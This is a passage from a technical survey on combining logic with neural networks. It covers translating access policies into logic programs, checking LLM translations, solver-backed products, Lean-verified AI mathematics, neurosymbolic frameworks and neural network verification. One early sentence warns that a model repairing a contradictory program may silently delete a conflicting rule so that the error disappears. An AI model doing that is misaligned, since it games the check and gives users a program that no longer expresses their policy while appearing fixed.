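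A solver can also find contradictions. Suppose the translated policy lets in every accompanied visitor but bans contractors. If Carl is both an accompanied visitor and a contractor, the program has no answer set, and someone has to decide which rule takes priority. If the records contain no such person, the conflict stays hidden unless someone uses the solver to search for possible conflicts. Theorem provers for classical logic need a separate consistency check, because every statement follows from contradictory premises. Without it, a prover would confirm both that Carl may enter and that he may not.

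One risk of automatic repair is that a model can make a contradictory program run by deleting one of the conflicting rules. The error message disappears, but the program no longer expresses the policy.

### "Only if" translated as "if"

"Visitors may enter only if accompanied" states a necessary condition. It keeps unaccompanied visitors out and leaves open what else a visitor may need. If e means that a visitor may enter and a means that the visitor is accompanied, the sentence says e → a. A tempting mistake is to write a → e instead. Suppose a language model makes this mistake with two sentences, the second being "Visitors may enter only if they have signed the safety form":

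```
may_enter(X) :- visitor(X), accompanied(X).
may_enter(X) :- visitor(X), signed(X).
```

Four visitors show the effect:

| Visitor | Accompanied | Signed | Policy | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | yes | yes | leaves it open | may enter |
| Dora | yes | no | may not enter | may enter |
| Eve | no | yes | may not enter | may enter |
| Finn | no | no | may not enter | may not enter |

If Dora asks why she may enter, the solver can give a valid proof: she is a visitor, she is accompanied, and every accompanied visitor may enter. The program has no syntax error or contradiction, so the solver reports no error.

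The mistake would have done less damage with only the first sentence. Under the closed-world assumption, the program would still have kept out unaccompanied visitors, and its error would have been to admit everyone else. With two sentences, the program admits a visitor who meets either requirement, even though both must hold.

A faithful translation states who is excluded:

```
excluded(X) :- visitor(X), not accompanied(X).
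excluded(X) :- visitor(X), not signed(X).
```

This excludes Dora, Eve and Finn and leaves Carl's case open, as the policy does. The door still has to open or stay shut for Carl, so someone must decide whether the two requirements are the only ones. The English text doesn't include that information, so a translator who supplies it is adding to the policy.

### When the text leaves something out

The closed-world assumption can change the meaning of a sentence even when the translation follows it word for word. Suppose a hospital's guideline says that patients with no penicillin allergy may have amoxicillin, a related drug:

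```
may_have(X, amoxicillin) :- patient(X), not allergic(X, penicillin).
```

Ben's record does not mention allergies, so the logic program concludes that he may have the drug. A first-order prover working from the same sentence and record could prove neither that Ben may have it nor that he may not. The program's conclusion is reasonable if staff ask every patient about allergies and record only the ones they find, but dangerous if nobody asked Ben.

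Answer set programming has a second kind of negation for this purpose. With `-allergic(X, penicillin)` in place of `not allergic(X, penicillin)`, the rule applies only if the program can derive that the patient has no allergy, for example from an entry in the record. Which version is right depends on how the hospital keeps its records, so the guideline alone doesn't give a language model enough information to choose between them.

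Because of errors like these, *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) warns that a solver may make an answer "look more rigorous without making it more correct" when the translation is unfaithful.

### Checking a translation

Sun and Meel's equivalence test needs a correct formula for comparison. Someone translating a new policy has no such formula and must rely on weaker checks.

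One way to catch a mistake in the program is to translate it back into English and have a person compare the result with the original policy. The first door rule should come back as "Accompanied visitors may enter", and an attentive reader will notice that the word "only" is missing. The model that translates back should not see the original policy, or it may repeat the policy's wording instead of describing the program. Even without the policy, it may guess the intended meaning from names such as `accompanied` and write a sentence that hides the mistake.

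Another check is to produce several translations and compare their answers. For *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each translated every problem independently, and solvers derived the answers. Comparing answers works well against random errors. If each of three translations had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time. But comparison won't reveal an error that every translation repeats, such as treating "only if" as "if".

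Li and colleagues measured such shared errors on ContractNLI. With a DeepSeek model, two separate readings agreed on a wrong answer 252 times. A language model then checked the extracted facts against the contract, which removed 63 of these wrong answers but also 51 correct ones. With another model, Seed, the check removed 14 correct answers and only 8 of 128 wrong ones. On the multi-step legal questions, a system that required two readings to agree raised accuracy from 87.9% to 97.1% for Kimi K3, but lowered it by 7.9 percentage points for DeepSeek and for a Qwen model. These two models tended to repeat the same error in both readings.

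Their system, CPUNeSy, also restricts the model to writing facts that no rule can derive. In the door program, the model could write `visitor(carl)` but not `may_enter(carl)`, so it could not state the conclusion as a premise. It could still write `accompanied(carl)` when Carl came alone, an error that the check against the source text is meant to catch.

Tests are the easiest way to involve people who know the policy but cannot read logic programs. A receptionist can immediately say that Dora, who has not signed the form, must stay outside, and the faulty program fails that test. It is harder to think of a case like Dora's beforehand. As with rules learned from examples, a solver can help by finding a visitor whom two candidate translations treat differently.

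Finally, a person can review the program line by line. In *HyperLogic*, every constraint must cite the statements in the problem that justify it, so a reviewer can compare each constraint with the statements it cites. This exposes invented rules fairly reliably. It is less useful for finding statements the model left out, unless the reviewer also checks each sentence of the original text for a matching rule.

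### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services made a product of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, generally available in August 2025. A customer uploads a policy document, and the service translates it into variables and logical rules. The customer can read, edit and test these rules. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, the service also translates the question and answer. A solver then checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on further assumptions. If several translations of the same text disagree, the service can report an ambiguity instead of a verdict.

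Amazon claimed "up to 99% verification accuracy" in its launch announcement. This is the company's own figure for the best case. A customer would need to know how often the service approves a wrong answer on policies like their own.

A mistake in translating the policy affects every answer that uses the faulty rule, while a mistake in translating a conversation affects only one answer. If the service had misread "only if" in the door policy and no reviewer had noticed, it would confirm a chatbot's statement that Dora may enter. The customer's own tests and review are therefore important to the product's safety.

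### Mathematics checked in Lean

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

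A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction used in the other two. Lean is very good at detecting sign errors in proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

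A complete Lean proof establishes that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file. OpenAI had published ten earlier results in August, and Quartz (2026) reported that their Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean. A reader still has to check that the files assume no extra axioms and that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines division by zero as 0 for convenience, so 1/0 = 0 is a theorem. A formal statement about fractions that doesn't exclude zero denominators may therefore differ from what its author intended.

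OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, from September 2026, illustrates another kind of mismatch. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find a solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If both are right, the problem is solved, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

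Formal checking saves mathematicians a lot of reading, because a theorem that takes a few lines to state can need hundreds of pages to prove. Someone who trusts Lean can concentrate on the statement and its definitions. Formal checking doesn't save nearly as much reading when an access policy is translated into a logic program, because every rule is part of the statement and someone has to compare each one with the original text.

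## Why machine learning practice has been slow to adopt declarative tools

Ciatto, Castigliò and Calegari (2022), in *Logic Programming library for Machine Learning*, called logic-based tools "technological islands" with few connections to the rest of AI. They thought researchers had enough ideas for combining logic with learning but lacked the software to try them. Their library lets Prolog programmers train neural networks without leaving Prolog, which is little help to an engineer who works in Python and has never written a logic program.

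The software has improved since then, yet Python libraries such as PyTorch, which compute gradients but do no logical reasoning, remain the standard tools. Most of the evidence about the reasons comes from people who build the alternatives. They have compared systems and described obstacles, which is only indirect evidence of how engineers choose tools.

### Three frameworks on four tasks

Sinha and colleagues programmed the same four tasks in DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS. The first was digit addition. The second was to learn which people are real and where they work, from synthetic data with only the truth of two combined statements as labels. The third involved properties of two short lists of numbers, and the fourth was to answer the question "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?" about simple drawings. The table gives training time per example and memory use.

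| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | 5.8 ms, 740 MB | 6.5 ms, 581 MB | 37.7 ms, 574 MB |
| People and places | 20.7 ms, 3,767 MB | 1.5 ms, 297 MB | 14.9 ms, 577 MB |
| Lists of numbers | 5.5 ms, 1,588 MB | 0.9 ms, 345 MB | 77.5 ms, 1,039 MB |
| Question about a drawing | 755.1 ms, 1,346 MB | 13.2 ms, 768 MB | 81.0 ms, 1,413 MB |

One pass through the 1,000 training drawings would take Scallop 13 seconds, DomiKnowS 81 seconds and DeepProbLog almost 13 minutes. With a million drawings, DeepProbLog would need nearly nine days per pass. It is probably slow here because its inference is exact. A drawing with five shapes has 20 ordered pairs that could make the answer "yes", and the solver must not count overlapping cases twice. Sinha and colleagues attribute DomiKnowS's slow training to the time spent loading all the data into memory as a graph.

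Small differences in the table mean little. Scallop took longer to answer a question about a drawing (22.7 ms) than to train on one, although training includes computing an answer. On digit addition, Maene and colleagues earlier found Scallop more than four times as fast as DeepProbLog, whereas here DeepProbLog is slightly faster. The table also does not report accuracy. The team's own group developed DomiKnowS, but the timings do not favor it.

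Hardware is one reason adoption has been slow. As Manhaeve and colleagues point out, most neurosymbolic systems run their symbolic part on the CPU and the neural network on the GPU. Moving data between them takes time and causes bugs when the code expects data on one device but it is on the other. KLay and Lobster now run the symbolic part on the GPU as well, so this obstacle is shrinking faster than the others.

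### The programmer's share of the work

DeepProbLog requires a second language, ProbLog, and the user has to write the code that turns raw data into ProbLog queries from scratch. The program for the lists of numbers also needed eight rules, one for each combination of the first list's two possible properties, the second list's two, and the two possible relations between the lists.

Scallop needs less data conversion, and one general rule covered all eight combinations. But programmers write its rules in Datalog and pass them to a Python function, so they still have to learn a second language.

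DomiKnowS keeps everything in Python and has ready-made components for reading data, but the programmer must learn its vocabulary of sensors, readers and learners, declare every possible query in advance, and then switch each one on or off. Its formulas look like first-order logic but have no fixed formal meaning. Sinha and colleagues regard this as useful flexibility, which may be right for training, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to prove something about a formula.

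These descriptions come from experienced users. Nobody timed programmers who were new to the frameworks, so the comparison cannot show which one is easiest to learn.

### Declarative learning-based programming

DomiKnowS grew out of a longer effort to make learned models ordinary parts of a program. *Declarative Learning-Based Programming as an Interface to AI Systems* (Kordjamshidi, Roth and Kersting, 2022) uses the example of extracting facts from the sentence "Washington works for Associated Press". The programmer declares concepts such as "person" and "works for", attaches a model to each, and states how the concepts are related. The system handles training and inference.

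Suppose one model thinks "Washington" is a place with probability 0.6 and a person with probability 0.4, and another finds the relation "works for" with probability 0.9. Taken separately, the likeliest answers say that a place works for a news agency. If the program contains the rule that only people work for organisations, three combinations remain:

- a person who works for Associated Press: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
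- a person without that relation: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04
- a place without that relation: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

The first wins, so the rule corrects the reading of "Washington". DomiKnowS can make such choices with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. The correction works because the relation model was confident and right, but the same rule would have spread the model's mistake if it had been wrong with equal confidence.

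Kordjamshidi and colleagues list six things that a language for AI applications should offer:

- easy handling of raw data
- ways to state expert knowledge
- ways to express uncertainty
- a choice of learning and reasoning methods
- models that programmers can reuse and combine
- intuitive high-level abstractions

They found that no existing approach offered all six, and concluded that users still needed to know far more about machine learning than most application programmers do. Their review is qualitative, but the later comparison of frameworks supports it.

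Few people have the necessary training in both logic and machine learning. Leech and colleagues counted only about 130 researchers in inductive logic programming in 2020. Writing the rules is also laborious and requires knowledge of both the subject and the framework. A newer version of DomiKnowS lets users describe a problem in English. A language model proposes concepts and relations, the user corrects them, and the model translates the user's constraints into logic. Users don't have to learn the syntax, but someone still has to check the translation for errors such as "only if" becoming "if".

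### One formula with five values

To compare neurosymbolic systems, a researcher has to write the same knowledge in several languages, which takes time and introduces errors. Van Krieken, Badreddine and colleagues (2024), in *ULLER*, propose a single language based on first-order logic. In it, digit addition looks like this:

∀x ∈ T ( n₁ := f(x.im1), n₂ := f(x.im2) ( n₁ + n₂ = x.sum ) )

For every example x in the dataset T, the network f reads two images, and the digits must add up to the label. The formula doesn't specify how to treat the network's uncertainty, because each system supplies its own semantics. In the earlier pair of images with the label 5, the first is a 3 with probability 0.8 or a 2 with probability 0.2, and the second is a 2 with probability 0.6 or a 3 with probability 0.4.

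| Semantics | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| Classical, using the likeliest digits | 1 |
| Probabilistic | 0.56 |
| Fuzzy, Gödel | 0.6 |
| Fuzzy, product | 0.52 |
| Fuzzy, Łukasiewicz | 0.4 |

A shared language would let researchers publish rules with data and run many systems on the same benchmark. This could help the field move beyond small tests such as digit addition. But the systems would still assign different degrees of truth to the same formula, so users would have to understand the semantics they choose.

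ULLER removes one common ambiguity. Suppose a formula states that a die shows a six and an even number. The probability is 1/6 if both conditions refer to the same throw, but 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 if they refer to separate throws. Ordinary logical notation can leave this open, whereas in ULLER the programmer must specify which throw each condition refers to.

The 2024 ULLER paper left a Python library for later. Schellhorn and Mossakowski (2026), in *NeSyCat*, found that ULLER defined truth separately for each semantics, repeated many rules and mishandled continuous probabilities. They replaced the separate definitions with a single one that takes the semantics as a parameter, using monads, a functional programming construct for computations that return, for example, a probability distribution instead of a single value. They have published initial versions in Python and Haskell. Manhaeve and colleagues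 nevertheless wrote in 2026 that ULLER had no public implementation, perhaps because they did not count another team's revised version. They also doubt that different research communities will accept one syntax, and offer DeepLog as a shared backend instead.

### A rule as a tensor equation

Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington wants to replace the whole collection of tools with one language. Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, starts from the observation that a Datalog rule and a common operation in neural networks are essentially the same. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a list has one index and a table has two. A relation such as `hosts` becomes a table of zeros and ones. Domingos's own example defines aunts, but the visitor rule of the door program works the same way:

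```
may_enter(X) :- visitor(X), hosts(Y, X), may_enter(Y).
```

E[x] = step( V[x] · Σ_y H[y,x] · E[y] )

V[x] is 1 if x is a visitor, H[y,x] is 1 if y hosts x, and E[y] is 1 if the program has already derived that y may enter. For Carl, the sum contains the term for Ana, 1 × 1, so the result is 1. For Dora, it contains the term for Ben, 1 × 0, so the result is 0. If Carl had two hosts who may enter, the sum would be 2. A second host doesn't make Carl any more entitled to enter, so the step function turns any positive number into 1 and everything else into 0.

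For learning, Domingos replaces the step function, which has no useful gradient, with the smooth function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s/T)). He claims that at temperature T = 0 the program makes only valid deductions, while at higher temperatures similar objects share conclusions. The formula as printed does not do this, because σ approaches 1 as T approaches 0 for any positive s, so two objects with a similarity of 0.1 would count as identical. Subtracting a threshold such as ½ from s first would fix this case.

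The size of the tables is a more practical problem. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (Shah and Zadrozny, 2026) starts with 1,727 parent-child links among 1,972 people in the Bible and correctly derives 33,945 ancestor relationships. This took 74 rounds and 163 seconds on a machine with a powerful GPU, but the time is weak evidence of GPU performance because the printed code uses NumPy, which normally runs on the CPU. Multiplying the full tables requires about 7.7 billion multiplications per round, or about 570 billion in total. If nobody has more than two recorded parents, a Datalog system that follows only existing links needs fewer than 70,000 matches. On a standard test of predicting missing links among 14,541 entities, the method scored 0.307, where 1 would mean always ranking the right answer first.

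Domingos suggests processing mostly empty tables with a database engine or compressing them into smaller, dense ones that suit a GPU. Compression causes occasional errors. When a program stores a set of N objects in D dimensions, the test for whether an object belongs to the set has noise with a standard deviation of about √(N/D). For 100 people and 1,000 dimensions this is 0.32, so with a threshold of ½ the test would wrongly accept about 6% of people outside the set, which is far too many for controlling entry to a building. With 10,000 dimensions the noise falls to 0.1 and such errors almost disappear.

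*Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that the match with Datalog holds only for a fixed list of objects. When the company hires someone, every table with an index for people has to grow, and the GPU code compiled for the old sizes no longer fits. The scheme does not cover full Prolog, which can build ever larger terms.

Domingos hopes Tensor Logic will spread first as a convenient extension of Python and eventually replace PyTorch. His 2025 paper lists a direct implementation for Nvidia GPUs as a next step. The equation neatly explains what logic and neural networks have in common, but it gives an engineer choosing software today little that existing libraries lack.

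### Compilers without correctness proofs

Several systems translate a program into part of a neural network. If the translation is wrong, the network may follow a different rule from the one in the source code. In *Compiling to linear neurons*, Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025) report that no such compiler, including Scallop's, came with a proof of correctness. They designed a small language, Cajal, and proved that its compiled programs behave as written.

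Cajal represents "true" as the list (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1). The program "if x then false else true" becomes a table of weights that swaps the two numbers. If a network gives x a 90% probability of being true, it supplies (0.9, 0.1), and the compiled program returns (0.1, 0.9). An "if" with an uncertain condition blends its two branches in proportion to these probabilities, so gradients can pass through it. For this to work, a program must generally use each variable exactly once.

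In one experiment, a network had to return an image of a handwritten 1 unchanged and turn every other digit into a 1. An ordinary three-layer network learned to produce the same picture of a 1 every time. A network with an "if" built in learned to turn other digits into a 1 and to copy most of the ones. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues say that some other ordinary network could probably solve the task. When the network with the "if" made a mistake, they could trace it to the part that decides whether the image is a 1, because they knew what that part was for.

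In another experiment, a network had to decide whether two digits were both even or both odd. The compiled program again helped it learn faster. However, the labels would be the same if both of its digit readers swapped even and odd, so this task has a reasoning shortcut that no compiler proof can rule out.

Cajal handles only true-or-false values and functions on them, not numbers or lists of unlimited size. The compiled network also grows quickly. A true-or-false value takes 2 numbers, a function between such values takes 4, a function between those functions takes 16, and the next level takes 256. The proof covers only the compiled part, and the Cajal paper accepts that the behaviour of the learned networks attached to it is hard or impossible to predict. Cajal shows that such proofs are possible, but it is not yet a tool for building applications.

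### The argument from scale

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but general methods that can use more computation eventually overtake it. On this view, engineers are right to ignore hand-written logic programs, and better tools would not change that, because larger models will soon make such programs unnecessary.

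Rules that replace training examples lose their value when examples are easy to get, and some of the experiments on small networks fit this pattern. DeepProbLog's lead over an ordinary network on single-digit sums nearly disappeared as the training data grew, and NeurASP's network soon read Sudoku boards correctly without the rules.

Language models show a similar trend on easy problems, where Prolog raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy far more than GPT-4's. The difference is much smaller in the share of errors removed, which was 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 40% for GPT-4.

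The best current evidence in favor of declarative tools is a 2026 test of Kimi K3 on multi-step legal questions, in which having a solver apply the rules cut the error rate from about 12% to about 1%. However, the developers of the best-performing system ran the test, an older solver-based method brought no gain, and a stronger model might not need a solver for these questions.

The argument from scale is most convincing for perception, where nobody can write good rules. It is weaker for rules that record a decision. A model cannot learn from photographs that a company has banned contractors from its building starting Monday. A large model can read the announcement and may apply it correctly nearly every time, but whether that is reliable enough depends on what happens when it fails. A company that needs to show an auditor why a door opened may want a rule and a proof even if the model is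 just as accurate.

Scale can also make declarative tools more useful. When a model produces hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, people cannot read them all, so there is more need to check their proofs in Lean.

### Where declarative tools have caught on

Declarative programming first succeeded in databases, where programmers have long used SQL without knowing how the system finds the rows. Machine learning has its own small declarative language in the `einsum` function of NumPy and PyTorch. The instruction `xy,yz->xz` specifies which indices to match and which to keep, and the library works out how to compute the result. Domingos builds Tensor Logic on this operation, which programmers adopted without having to learn logic programming.

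Developers working with language models use grammar-constrained decoding to get output in a valid format, and policy languages to state what a program or an agent may access. Amazon sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a policy.

In all these cases, the symbols exist before the rule is applied. No network has to read a column name, a token or a user account from pixels, so reasoning shortcuts are not a concern. Amazon's service is a partial exception because a language model must first translate the text, and that translation is the service's weakest point. The rules act on a query or an output, so engineers can add them without retraining the model or sending gradients through a solver. One grammar or policy can also serve thousands of requests, which justifies the work of writing it.

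The door program could be adopted in the same way. A company that already has a face recogniser could give the program the name the recogniser returns and have it check the personnel records for suspensions. The engineers would not have to change the recogniser or learn DeepProbLog, and if the rules caused problems, they could remove them in an afternoon.

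## Specifying and proving properties of a trained network

A door program can stop a suspended employee whom the face recogniser has correctly identified, but it cannot check whether the recogniser identified the right person. To learn more about the network, the company can write a rule as a specification and give it to a verifier along with the network. A proof covers every input in a region, usually infinitely many, whereas tests cover only the photographs that somebody tried.

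Cordeiro and colleagues state the problem for a network f that turns m numbers into n numbers. A precondition P describes the inputs of interest, and a postcondition Q describes the acceptable outputs:

∀x ∈ ℝᵐ: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. If it proves that none exists, the property holds.

### Robust labels and oncoming aircraft

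The most common specification is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input x̂ have only small effects on the output:

∀x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

For a classifier, engineers usually ask that the label stay the same when the input changes slightly. If a photograph of Ana has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.01, then P lets every pixel become lighter or darker by up to 0.01, and Q requires Ana's score to remain the highest. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network cannot learn this property from data alone, because the formula covers images that are in no dataset.

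Other specifications come from the meaning of the data. The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks take five measurements, such as the distance, angle and speed of an approaching aircraft, and score five options: "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The network recommends the option with the lowest score. Property 3 requires that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving closer, the network does not recommend "clear of conflict".

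In the formal version, P gives an interval for each measurement, so someone has to decide how many degrees still count as "directly ahead". If y₀ is the score for "clear of conflict" and y₁ to y₄ are the scores for the turns, the verifier looks for an input in those intervals with

y₀ ≤ y₁, y₀ ≤ y₂, y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄.

If no such input exists, the network satisfies property 3. Its recommendations may still be bad, since a network that always recommended a strong left turn would also satisfy the property.

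### How a verifier searches

Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) for an input z. Each unit is either on and passes z through, or off and outputs 0. Once the verifier fixes the state of every unit, the network is a linear function and is easy to check. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, so verifiers use bounds to avoid checking most of them.

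A tiny network with one input and three ReLU units shows how:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x can be anything from −2 to 2, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The fastest method computes an interval for each unit separately. ReLU(x + 1) is at most 3, ReLU(x) is at least 0 and ReLU(x − 1) is at most 1, so y is at most 4. This bound is too high because it uses x = 2 for two of the units and x ≤ 0 for the other.

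Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper bounds for ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x − 1) are 3(x + 2)/4 and (x + 2)/4, which add up to x + 2. With α = ½, the lower bound for ReLU(x) is x/2. Together they give y ≤ (x + 2) − x = 2, which is better but still above 1.5.

The verifier now splits the problem into two cases at the middle unit, ReLU(x).

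- If x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) are both 0, and ReLU(x + 1) is at most (x + 2)/2, so y ≤ 1.
- If x ≥ 0, the units ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x) are on, and ReLU(x − 1) is at most x/2. Then y ≤ (x + 1) − 2x + x/2 = 1 − x/2, which is again at most 1.

This proves the property with one split. Larger networks may need many thousands of splits, and a good verifier splits the units where this tightens the bounds most.

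### Why the problem is NP-complete

No known method is fast on every network. The benchmark SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, shows why by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For a condition such as "a or b or not c", a unit can compute ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. One output adds up the failures. Another can add up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x, and this sum is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

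An input for which both sums are 0 is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore quickly solve all such puzzles and every other problem in NP. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is also in NP, because a linear solver can quickly check for one once the state of each unit is given. The problem is therefore NP-complete.

This is a statement about the worst case. The benchmark has 100 puzzles with up to 100 variables each, and 50 of the puzzles have solutions. In 2025, three verifiers found a solution or proved that none exists for all 100 puzzles. A fourth, PyRAT, solved all 50 solvable puzzles but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable.

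### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven tools and 25 sets of tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splits and runs on a GPU. Its results show roughly what is feasible:

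| Task | Parameters | Input dimensions | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

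"Solved" means that the tool found either a proof or a counterexample. For ACAS Xu, it found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so the network violated the property in about a quarter of the solved checks. The time limit was 116 seconds per check, whereas some of the original checks had taken days or never finished.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but some of its verification tasks allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly, so they are much smaller and less accurate than the models companies deploy.

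The table may understate how well verification works for photographs and transformers, because the benchmark designers, the α,β-CROWN team, had removed cases that a simple bound could settle.

### Is specification a language problem?

Cordeiro and colleagues argued in January 2025 that the field had concentrated on algorithms and neglected the languages in which people write specifications. Most verifiers read two files. One contains the network in ONNX, a common exchange format, and the other contains the property in VNN-LIB. A robustness property for an image in VNN-LIB looks roughly like this:

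```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.49))
(assert (<= X_0 0.51))
...
(assert (or (>= Y_0 Y_7) (>= Y_1 Y_7) ...))
```

Cordeiro and colleagues give an example with 792 inputs. Each input needs a declaration and two bounds, so the file has 2,376 lines before the outputs, although the mathematical definition fits on one line. Each test image needs its own file, and nobody can proofread thousands of them.

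The last line of the example shows another risk. In VNN-LIB, users can only ask whether a counterexample exists, so they have to negate the property by hand. If the right label is 7, a counterexample is an image for which at least one other score is as high as Y_7. A user who writes `and` instead of `or` asks for an image for which all nine other scores are as high. The verifier may correctly report that no such image exists, and the user will conclude that the network is robust.

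VNN-LIB also lacked a formal semantics, which would define exactly the mathematical problem a file represents. ONNX lacked one too. Its documentation described convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence that did not say what the operation computes. A VNN-LIB file could describe only one network and could not refer to its hidden layers, so users could not directly compare two networks or two runs of the same one.

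The VNN-COMP benchmarks support this complaint, since some designers changed the network to work around the limits of VNN-LIB. A property of power grids involves sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the designers built these functions into the network. In a benchmark about aircraft taxiing, the permitted output depends on the input. VNN-LIB could not express this conveniently, so the designers added connections that copy the input to the output.

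The design of a specification language mainly affects whether a proof, once found, is about the intended property. But a better language will not make an NP-complete problem easy, and VNN-LIB's verbosity is not why any of the 75 unsolved transformer tasks failed.

### Vehicle and CAISAR

Two research languages let people write specifications at a higher level and generate the VNN-LIB files or other solver queries automatically. In Vehicle, the central line of a specification can be as short as

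```
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

with `safeInput` and `safeOutput` defined above it in ordinary units. The compiler does the negation. The user can also apply one property to every image in a dataset without copying the images into the specification. Vehicle is dependently typed, which means that the type of an image can include its size, so the compiler rejects a 28 × 28 image if the network expects 32 × 32. Besides the training loss and the verifier queries, Vehicle can produce a statement for the proof assistant Agda from the same specification. Two of its designers, Kokke and Komendantskaya, took part in the PADL panel.

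CAISAR, from the French research agency CEA, builds on WhyML, a language for program verification. It can send one specification, which may involve several networks, to all leading verifiers. CAISAR's types cannot include the dimensions of an input, so a mismatch in dimensions may only appear when the program runs. Vehicle has a more expressive language but works with far fewer verifiers and cannot combine several on one problem. CAISAR is better suited to someone who only wants the strongest available verifier, while Vehicle is better suited to a proof about a larger program.

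### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changed

In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give the VNN-LIB format a formal grammar, a type system and a semantics, and check in Agda that the definitions are consistent with one another. A file can now refer to several networks, to several inputs and outputs of each, and to hidden layers.

This helps with a property such as "more speed never means less braking", which compares two runs of one network. Users of the old format had to merge two copies into a single ONNX file, which was then no longer the file that ran in the car. In the new format, the second declaration refers to the first:

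```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,4])
  (declare-output Brake float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V float32 [1,4])
  (declare-output Brake2 float32 [1,1]))
(assert (< X[0,0] V[0,0]))
(assert (> Brake[0,0] Brake2[0,0]))
```

A solution to this query is a pair of inputs where the faster car brakes less. `equal-to` specifies that both networks are the same file, so the solver can reuse its bounds. Assertions still refer to one number at a time, so it takes three more lines to require that the other three inputs agree. The format also still has no "for all", so people or higher-level tools have to negate the property. VNN-LIB 2.0 removes ambiguity and can express more, but it is not much easier to read.

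ONNX still lacks a formal semantics, so Roy and colleagues list what a network format must define, such as its number types and the function each network computes, and define VNN-LIB relative to that list. A new version of ONNX therefore doesn't require a new version of VNN-LIB. But until someone supplies the missing definitions for ONNX, a query will remain imprecise wherever it depends on the meaning of the network. In 2024, an ONNX working group began to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

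### The embedding gap

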